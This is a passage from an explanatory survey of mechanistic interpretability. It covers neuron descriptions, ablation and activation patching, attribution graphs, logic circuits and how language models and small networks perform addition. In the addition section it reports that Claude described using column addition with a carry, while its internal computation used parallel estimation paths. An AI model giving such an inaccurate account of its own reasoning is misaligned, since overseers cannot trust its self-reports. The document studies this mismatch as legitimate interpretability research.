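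Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero at each step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to 2.06, and the model would typically give the correct next token about 6% less probability. They then grouped the occasions on which each neuron fired by which parts of the network drove it and which parts used its output. Most neurons had a single group, or one group that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. They concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

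Given a description of a neuron, a judge model could tell text that makes the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy. If a neuron fired only on Texan contracts, the description "legal documents" would be too broad but would still pass, because random text is seldom a legal document. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. Text written from the descriptions also made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult if the descriptions were wrong.

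All of these results come from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons for each token. The first result differs in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured what share of their neurons 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, whose models use all their neurons for every token, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold. Tigges and colleagues found that strong activations are the easiest to describe precisely, so a model that depends on more of its weak ones will probably be harder to explain.

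The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want to understand models partly to anticipate how they will behave in untested situations. A neuron that looks simple on ordinary text might do something else on inputs missing from the researchers' collection. The technical paper has a mild example, a neuron for Colorado that on rare occasions responds to tornadoes.

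Researchers outside Goodfire have reached similar conclusions about neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which came out months before Cammarata's essay, found that circuits made of neurons performed as well as equally small circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. In November, Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, tried describing neurons by what they add to the model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes to the answer "John" both for a question about password-cracking software (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the inputs, which have nothing obvious in common, missed the connection. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they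 sampled.

A neuron with a clear meaning may still work poorly for a particular task. In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. People defined the category of harmful text, and a trained classifier can combine evidence from as many neurons as it needs to match their definition.

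## Finding which representations the model uses

A probe can find information in a model's activations that has no effect on the answer. Suppose a model is adding 47 and 28. One activation is 1 because the units column carries, and another is 1 because the first number is odd. A later layer adds the first activation to 4 and 2 to get the tens digit, but no later layer responds to the second. Probes would detect both the carry and the odd number with perfect accuracy. Setting the first activation to 0 would change the answer from 75 to 65, but setting the second to 0 would not affect it.

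Researchers can test for such effects by ablation, which removes the contribution of one part of the network, or by activation patching, which replaces a part's activations with those from another run of the same model. They then check how the output changes.

### Ablation

The simplest kind of ablation sets activations to zero, but an activation of zero doesn't necessarily mean "no information". Suppose an activation is 11 when the units column carries and 9 when it doesn't. Later layers have never received a 0 there, so they may make errors because the value is unfamiliar rather than because the carry is missing. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, warns that zero ablation is especially likely to produce activations outside the model's normal range.

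Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many prompts, here about 10. This removes the information about the carry and keeps the activation near its usual size, although 10 never occurs in practice. Resample ablation copies the value from a run on another prompt, so it is always 9 or 11. If the other sum also carries, the copied value is the same as the original and the test is uninformative. The researcher therefore needs many samples, or a prompt whose sum doesn't carry.

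Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant, because other parts may compensate. In 2022 Kevin Wang and his colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". They found attention heads, called name movers, that copy "Mary" to the output. When they ablated one, backup heads that normally contribute little took over the copying. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a measurement in which this kind of compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 2 to the logit of the right answer would lower the logit by only 0.6.

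### Activation patching

Ablation is also unspecific. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a model can represent that the text is in English, that it concerns a particular landmark and that a place should come next. Removing an activation might disrupt any of these, whereas patching tests only what differs between two prompts.

To find where a model represents the landmark, a researcher could use "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the changed prompt, which researchers call corrupted. The model runs three times:

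1. It runs on the clean prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. It runs on the corrupted prompt, which gives a baseline.
3. It runs on the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activations of one part, such as one layer at one word, with the saved ones.

If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the saved activations carried enough information about the landmark to change the answer. The researcher then repeats the third run for other parts.

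The usual output measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale it so that 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean result:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after patching. The effect is $(2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.75$. A logit difference of $d$ means that "Paris" is $e^d$ times as probable as "Rome". The odds of "Paris" over "Rome" are therefore about 55 to 1 in the clean run, 1 to 7 in the corrupted run and 12 to 1 after patching.

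This result shows that the patched activations distinguish the two landmarks and that the rest of the network can use the difference. It does not show that 75% of the computation happens in that part. If the information passes through ten layers in turn, patching any one of them may give a high score, so the scores can add up to far more than 1. Patching activations shows where information takes effect during a run, and *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes this from evidence about which weights the information comes from.

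The score can also rise because "Rome" became less likely, even if "Paris" became no more likely. A patch that broke the model, leaving it with no preference between the two cities, would have an effect of 2/6, or 0.33. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking each answer separately.

The prompts determine what a patch can reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest pairing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation to find where the model represents the language. Pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" would instead help find the parts of the model that determine which fact about the Colosseum it recalls.

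### Sufficient or necessary

Researchers can patch clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, or patch corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the clean ones were needed to produce it.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the logit for "Prize". When the corrupted prompt is two random words, restoring the neuron's clean activation brings back "Prize", but restoring the head's clean output doesn't, because the neuron still isn't receiving "Peace". Patching corrupted activations into the clean run finds both components, because corrupting either one breaks the answer.

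If two parts can each produce the answer alone, as with backup heads, the results are reversed. Restoring either part brings the answer back, but corrupting either one changes little because the other still works. The head in the Nobel example carries relevant information, yet patching it alone leaves the output unchanged. This is a counterexample to *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts and interprets an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information is elsewhere.

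### How the set-up changes the result

In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and their colleagues used patching to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the model's representation of the subject, and concluded that recall depends heavily on neurons in the early-middle layers at the subject's last word. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment but replaced the subject with a similar one, such as using the Colosseum in place of the Eiffel Tower. The peak effect in those layers was two to five times as high with noise as with a swap.

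Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's mechanism as well as removing information. In the sentence about John and Mary, the name-mover heads normally gave "Mary" 58% of their attention. When noise was added to the second "John", they gave 26% to "Mary" and 21% to "John". Swapping the name instead produced a normal sentence with the roles reversed, and the heads behaved normally. This is a good reason to prefer swaps, though Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the results with noise are illusory.

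The original study also patched several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda found that, when noise was used to corrupt the input, the peak effect of patching a group of layers together was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone. The layers may do something together that none can do alone, so a strong result for a group doesn't show that any single layer in it is important.

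The results also depend on which words the researcher changes. In GPT-2 small, changing the second "John" revealed at most one of the three main name movers, while changing the first "John" and "Mary" usually revealed all three.

Researchers can also miss a part's role because of how they measure the output. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that lower the logit of the correct name. In one experiment, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda therefore missed one of the two heads when they measured probabilities, but found it when they measured logit differences.

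### Attribution graphs

Patching requires the researcher to choose which parts to test. An attribution graph instead maps which features affect each other and the answer on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) builds these graphs with a cross-layer transcoder. Like other transcoders, it learns many features that together reproduce what a model's neurons do. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

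Substituting the transcoder for the neurons produces a replacement model that is easier to interpret but only roughly similar to the original. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong and prompts that were very easy for it.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model for each prompt they study by adding error terms equal to the difference between the neurons' real output and the transcoder's. They also keep the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run. The corrected model's output matches the original's exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

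With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of separate contributions. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the first feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on that prompt. If a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 from features for Texas, 2 from features for capitals and 0.5 from features for Dallas, its total input is 5.5. Tracing such contributions back from the answer can give millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential ones and group similar features by hand.

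The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by changing the same features in that model. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the 18-layer model and found that the graphs predicted the effects on later features fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But the effects of a change in the corrected replacement model diverged increasingly from those in the original over successive layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for effects on nearby layers than on distant ones.

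### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person who didn't know the answer by heart would think of Texas first. A model could also represent Texas as an intermediate step, or it could associate Dallas and capitals directly with Austin.

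In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the features that promote capitals then both promote "Austin". To check this in Claude itself, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each group of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features that promote capitals made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

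To test the intermediate step directly, they first ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". For some swaps to places that are not US states, they had to activate the replacement features more strongly.

The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas. The model therefore seems to use an intermediate step and a direct association at the same time, and both favour "Austin". After the swap, the prompt still mentioned Dallas, so any direct association still favoured "Austin", but the California features outweighed it. The swap is strong evidence that the state affects the answer, but it doesn't show how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers chose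 the strength of the intervention.

Both steps rely on memorised facts, but so would a person's reasoning. The swap matters because the second step worked with a different state, and a system that had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin would have no state to replace. Yang, Kassner and colleagues address the same problem with behavioural tests in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* One example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" only because her name often appears near it, so they exclude questions whose subject and answer may have appeared together in training. The Dallas question would probably be excluded too, so evidence from inside the model is especially useful here.

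The Dallas case shows that a model can take an intermediate step without writing it out, but not how often models do so. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from these successes. In nearly all the prompts they examined, including addition problems, the model used several routes to the answer in parallel.

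These failures occur partly because the graphs take the attention heads' behaviour as given. Ameisen and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where option B is 1945. The graph shows that the model answers "B" because of a feature that is active on that option. It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that depends on which positions the attention heads attend to.

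### Separating recall from reasoning

The Dallas question combines recalled facts. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) investigated whether recall and reasoning depend on different parts of a network. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 28 layers, on 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions. A typical recall question asks for the capital of France. The reasoning questions included linguistics puzzles, which require working out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences.

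Researchers identified layers, heads and neurons that behaved differently on the two kinds of question. They then disabled these parts by zeroing or replacing their activations, and measured the change in accuracy.

| Parts disabled | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall parts | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning parts | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts, equal in number | −2% | −2% |

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation when they see it in patients with brain damage. It is more informative than a single selective loss, which might only mean that one task is easier to disrupt.

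The evidence is thin, however. A 15% drop on 30 questions is four or five questions, with a sampling error of about 6.5 percentage points. The two sets of questions also differ in more than the need for reasoning. The parts of the model that matter for puzzles in an unfamiliar language might be handling strange words or long prompts rather than reasoning. A model can answer another of the reasoning questions by recall, because the question asks which continent Paris is in after stating that Paris is the capital of France and France is in Europe.

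The paper also contradicts itself about where reasoning happens. It places recall mainly in early layers and reasoning in late ones, but its list of consistently specialised layers gives 1, 2 and 18 for reasoning and includes 17, 19 and 25 for recall. The abstract claims the same pattern for Llama 3 and Mistral models, but the experimental set-up names only Qwen and the conclusion leaves the other two for future work. The results suggest that damaging this model can affect some tasks more than others, but they don't establish that it has a general circuit for reasoning.

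### Following a truth value

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more controlled task. In a typical prompt, A is true, B is false and C = (¬A or ¬B), where ¬ means "not", and the model must give the truth value of C without writing any steps. The answer is true. Changing B to true makes the answer false, so the two prompts form a natural pair for patching.

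The researchers tested four open-weight models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) on one-step and two-step problems covering 11 rules of logic. They shuffled the variable names so that a model could not succeed by associating a letter with an answer. They measured the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the wrong one.

The researchers first used mean ablation on whole sections of the prompt, one layer at a time. Ablating the facts did the most damage in the early layers, ablating the formula in the middle layers, and ablating the final question in the late layers. The layers kept this order when the researchers put the formula before the facts, which suggests that the models don't simply process a prompt in the order it is written.

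Patching then showed where the information was. When the facts came first, restoring clean activations had the most effect at the word "True" or "False" in the early layers, at the end of the formula in the middle layers, and at the end of the question in the late layers. The facts still had some influence in the late layers, especially on harder problems, and the correlation between a rule's difficulty and this late influence averaged about 0.45.

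Chen and colleagues also identified three kinds of attention head by what they attend to. Splitting heads attend to the commas that separate parts of the prompt. Transmission heads move information from within a section to the section's last word. Fact-retrieval heads attend from the formula or the question back to the truth values. The table shows how much mean ablation of these heads changed the probability difference in Qwen3-14B when the facts came first.

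| Top heads ablated | Fact-retrieval | Transmission | Splitting | All three kinds | Random other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.09 | −0.39 | +0.02 |
| 16 | −0.37 | −0.43 | −0.14 | −0.53 | +0.03 |
| 32 | −0.58 | −0.51 | −0.21 | −0.62 | +0.05 |
| 64 | −0.74 | −0.72 | −0.39 | −0.81 | +0.04 |

The probability difference can't exceed 1, so a change of −0.81 leaves the model with little or no preference for the right answer. Ablating random other heads did no harm, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. With 64 heads, the separate effects of ablating the three kinds of head add up to −1.85, more than twice their joint effect. This makes sense if the heads depend on each other, because moving a truth value to the right place doesn't help unless a head retrieves it.

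The evidence is weaker for the other two model families. In Llama, ablating eight heads of any kind did about as much damage as ablating 64, so the roles were not clearly separate. In Mistral, ablating random heads also did serious damage. Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs of prompts where the model got both answers right. When the facts came first, the Qwen models got both right in about 76% of pairs, compared with 38% for Llama and 35% for Mistral. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time, so many of the Llama and Mistral pairs may be lucky guesses, which would make any pattern harder to see.

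For the Qwen models, this is good evidence that the answer depends on truth values the model retrieves from the prompt. It doesn't show which logical operation the model performs on them. In the example, C is true whenever at least one of the facts is false, so a model could get the right answer by checking whether the word "False" appears among the facts, without applying "not" and "or". Both methods need heads that retrieve the truth values. Chen and colleagues measured when the neurons matter but not what they compute, so either method would fit their results.

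## How models add numbers, and how people do

In the logic task, researchers could follow the truth values through the Qwen models but not the operation that combined them. With addition, they have come closer to recovering the operation. Addition is also useful for comparing models with people, because schools teach an explicit method, column addition.

### Adding by rotation

The clearest results come from tiny networks trained only to add. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers.

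The model soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, as you would expect if it had memorised the answers. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late jump grokking.

The finished network represents each number $a$ as a point on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w$ is a constant. The point has the coordinates $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

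$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Each hour on a clock is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Their coordinates are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). The identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which are the coordinates of 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 12, because 390 degrees and 30 degrees are the same point.

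Each possible answer $c$ then gets a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest, at 1, when $c$ is right. If the network used only one circle, and the numbers from 0 to 112 went round it once, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, and a little noise could put one of them ahead. The network instead uses five circles, on which the numbers go round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and its neighbours about −2.

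Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by deleting parts of the computation. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while deleting everything else lowered its loss by 70%. When they removed the five cosines and five sines from what the neurons pass on, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by assigning equal probability to all 113 answers. The explanation is therefore close to complete for this small network.

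They also traced how the method developed during training. For the first 1,400 passes the network only memorised. Over the next 8,000 it relied more and more on the five frequencies, although its loss on unseen sums hardly changed. The sudden improvement on unseen sums came afterwards, as weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, removed what the network had memorised. Weight decay favours rotation because rotation gets the same answers with smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks did not grok at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this idea of competing circuits led to the successful prediction of ungrokking, in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising.

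For thousands of passes, then, a behavioural test would have found little except memorisation while a general procedure was already forming.

### A different algorithm for the same sums

*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) compares this method, which researchers call the Clock algorithm, to the way people read a clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a very similar network learned a different algorithm, so networks don't necessarily find the solution familiar to people.

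"The Clock and the Pizza" describes networks trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and learned the Clock algorithm, which has to multiply the coordinates of one number's point by those of the other's. Attention makes that multiplication possible. Another had fixed attention, which could not vary with the input, and learned to average the two points instead.

On a clock face, 10 and 3 add up to 1 o'clock, which is at 30 degrees. The point halfway between them is at 15 degrees, half that angle. The numbers 5 and 8 also add up to 1 o'clock, and the point halfway between them is at 195 degrees, directly across the centre from 15. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. Zhong and colleagues called this the Pizza algorithm because the regions around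 these lines look like pizza slices.

The Pizza algorithm has a weakness that the Clock algorithm doesn't share. On a clock, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have the centre as their midpoint even though their sums differ. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The network compensates by using several circles, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one is usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%. The Clock network scored 100% with three.

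Marking the answers of the intact networks would not reveal which algorithm each one uses, but the logits do. The Pizza algorithm multiplies the score of every answer by an extra factor:

$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|$$

The network should therefore be less confident when $a$ and $b$ are far apart on the circle, even when it is right. For the network with fixed attention, a formula with this factor explained about 99% of the variation in the logits from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

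Changing the network's width or attention strength could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. If a one-layer network with a single task has no one natural way to add, there is little reason to expect a language model to learn the school method just because it works.

### 36 + 59 in Claude

Language models learn addition from text that happens to contain sums. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, using an attribution graph like the one for the Dallas question. They found two main parallel paths. One estimates the total from the approximate sizes of the numbers. The other works with the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which promotes totals ending in 5.

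The two paths together determine the answer, though neither is enough alone. If one path narrows the total to between 88 and 97 and the other gives a last digit of 5, the total must be 95. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one with a given last digit, so the estimate can be off by several units without changing the result.

The school method needs a carry because it adds the tens column separately, and 3 + 5 gives only 8. The estimate uses the whole numbers, so it comes out near 95 without a carry. But when asked how it got 95, Claude answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

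This explanation describes how people add on paper, but it is a poor description of what the graph shows. Claude may have learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and to add by being trained to predict totals. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that the two match. The explanation is right that the last digit comes from 6 and 9, but a teacher who used the rest of it to diagnose Claude's mistakes would look for errors in a carrying step that Claude never performed.

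### Heuristics or a helix?

Two studies of open-weight models reached conclusions that sound incompatible. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or simple memorisation. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) concluded in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that they add using the Clock algorithm.

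Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on all four arithmetic operations. Using patching, they found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the middle and late layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the performance.

Many of these neurons fire in a recognisable pattern. One fires on subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and slightly raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to whether a number is even, or to its remainder after division. Each neuron slightly raises the logits of many answers, and the correct answer gets the largest total increase. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons in Llama 3 8B to at least one such pattern, though a 60% overlap was enough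 to count as a match.

The researchers then switched off the neurons one type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that the type should help with, a larger drop than on other problems. Other heuristics still supported the right answer, so accuracy did not fall to zero. The problems Llama got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support.

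Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how the models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and fitted the activations for a number $a$ with one straight line and four circles:

$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right]^{\top} \qquad T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

Here $C$ is a table of fitted weights and $T$ is the period, which is how far you count before returning to the same point on a circle. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

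Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use this shape by patching the fitted helix into GPT-J in place of the real activations. The logit of the right answer rose by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a fit with powers of $a$ instead of circles. The helix therefore carries most of the information that matters for addition. The helix fit worked less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

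The circles may also explain why Claude's two paths work. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same as 180, the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95. If each result could be off by up to 15 degrees, the error on the large circle would be about four units, so the total would be somewhere from 91 to 99. On the small circle, the digits are 36 degrees apart, so the nearest digit would still be 5. The rough size and the exact last digit again give 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

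The paper's title claims a little more than its experiments establish. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that GPT-J represents the two numbers as helices and that layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for their sum. They suspect that those layers use the trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate that step. Another method, perhaps one closer to the Pizza algorithm, could also produce the helix for the sum from the other two.

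### The neurons behind the circles

Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models can't explain their disagreement. Much of it can come from describing the computation at different levels. For example, a neuron that fires whenever a sum ends in 5 is a heuristic about last digits when examined alone, but it is also part of a circle with period 10 that many neurons represent together.

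In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this reading, although they did not set out to settle the dispute. They found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that are central to addition. Switching them off lowered accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron fires in a simple repeating pattern, as a heuristic would, and adds an arrow in the plane of the circle with its period. The arrows in a group add up to one that points to the sum.

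They also tested whether the mechanism works outside ordinary sums. To answer "What month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. Its representations of the months form a circle of twelve, but it doesn't rotate around that circle as the small networks do. Patching activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Patching in the other direction usually produced 14, or sometimes 114. Even when the model named the wrong month, its activations often contained the right total.

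The same neurons add hours, weekdays, months and plain numbers, which counts against the idea that a "bag of heuristics" is only a loose pile of associations. But Nikankin and colleagues are right that the result is less general than a textbook algorithm. The neurons' periods suit counting in tens, and Llama 3.1 8B does badly when asked outright for a sum modulo 7, 12 or 24. GPT-4's poor results in base 9 may have a similar cause, though nobody has published the neuron data needed to check. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) warns against speaking of "the" addition circuit. The warning is sensible because Feucht and colleagues studied only one layer of one model and suspect they missed neurons with longer periods.

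### Adding on paper and in the head

A person adding in columns works on single digits from right to left and writes down the carry. Llama 3 reads any number up to 999 as one token, so it doesn't start with separate digits and has to work out the last digit of 36, for example, from its representation of the whole number. Nikankin and colleagues point out that models that read each digit separately might add differently.

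Mental addition is a closer match to Claude's method. For 36 + 59, many people would add 60 to 36 and take away 1. Others would add 30 and 50, then 6 and 9, and combine 80 with 15. A shopper with a 100-euro note might stop at "a bit under 100", which is much like Claude's estimate. Most adults remember that 6 and 9 make 15, much as Claude has a feature for that pair of last digits.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that models differ from people in using several different mechanisms in parallel. The contrast is clear for someone adding on paper but weaker for mental arithmetic, where people also seem to combine different kinds of information. In 1984 Lester Krueger and Elizabeth Hallford found that people reject a wrong sum faster when it is odd and should be even, or the reverse. In 1991 Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent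 Cohen described a man with brain damage who could no longer add 2 and 2 reliably but still knew that 9 was far too much. These findings show that people can use parity and approximate size to judge a sum, but not that they combine a size with a last digit as Claude does.

A model could actually use column addition when it writes out its working. If it writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" and uses that 1 in the next step, the written steps follow the school method, even if the network used circular representations of numbers to get the 15. Claude's explanation would then be roughly accurate. It was wrong for 36 + 59 because Claude had answered without writing any steps.

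### Which mistakes to expect

Different methods should go wrong in different ways. The table shows some slips that could occur with 36 + 59.

| Method | Slip | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Column addition | Forgetting the carry | 85 |
| Adding 60 and subtracting 1 | Forgetting to subtract | 96 |
| Combining a size with a last digit | Estimate too low or too high | 85 or 105 |
| Combining a size with a last digit | Last digit slightly wrong | 94 or 96 |

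An answer of 85 could come from a forgotten carry or a low estimate, so a single wrong answer doesn't show which method produced it. A hundred wrong answers would be more useful, because forgotten carries always make the total too small, while estimates can be too small or too large. Feucht and colleagues deliberately produced one of these errors by switching off two neurons that track whether a sum is odd or even, which made the model give more probability to the numbers next to the right one.

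Longer sums separate the methods better. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer one digit at a time from the left, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates a "carry potential", the total of the columns to the right measured in units of the current column:

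$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

where $r_1$ is the total of the next column to the right, $r_2$ the one after it, and so on. The true carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. For 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential at the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. If the model's estimate of $\Phi$ is noisy, it should make most of its mistakes when $\Phi$ is close to a whole number, and it should be wrong by one in either direction. Wen and colleagues report this pattern.

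Two easier sums, 1,234 + 4,765 and 1,234 + 4,211, show how this differs from column addition. Neither needs a carry, so someone adding in columns should find them about equally easy. But at the thousands column, the potential is 0.999 for the first and 0.445 for the second. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the model would add a false carry almost half the time in the first sum and practically never in the second.

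Activations in the model's last layer change smoothly as $\Phi$ increases, but this shows only an association. Wen and colleagues also trained probes to read the column total and the potential, and used the probes to correct digits as the model wrote. This fixed many errors, so the information needed for the right digit was often present when the model wrote the wrong one. Someone who adds long numbers in their head from the left also has to guess whether a carry is coming, and might make the same mistakes. Giving people and models the same sums, with the potentials spread evenly between whole numbers, would test this.

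## Judging whether a recovered explanation is correct

The Clock and Pizza networks give the same sums, and researchers could tell them apart only because somebody had thought of both algorithms. More often, a researcher has one explanation in mind, finds activations that fit it, and has to decide whether to believe it. Five questions can help:

1. Does the explanation score better than one for a network that has learned nothing?
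2. Does the model need the part that the explanation names?
3. Is that part enough to produce the behaviour?
4. Do other explanations fit the evidence equally well?
5. Does the explanation predict what the model will do on new inputs?

### Comparison with a random network

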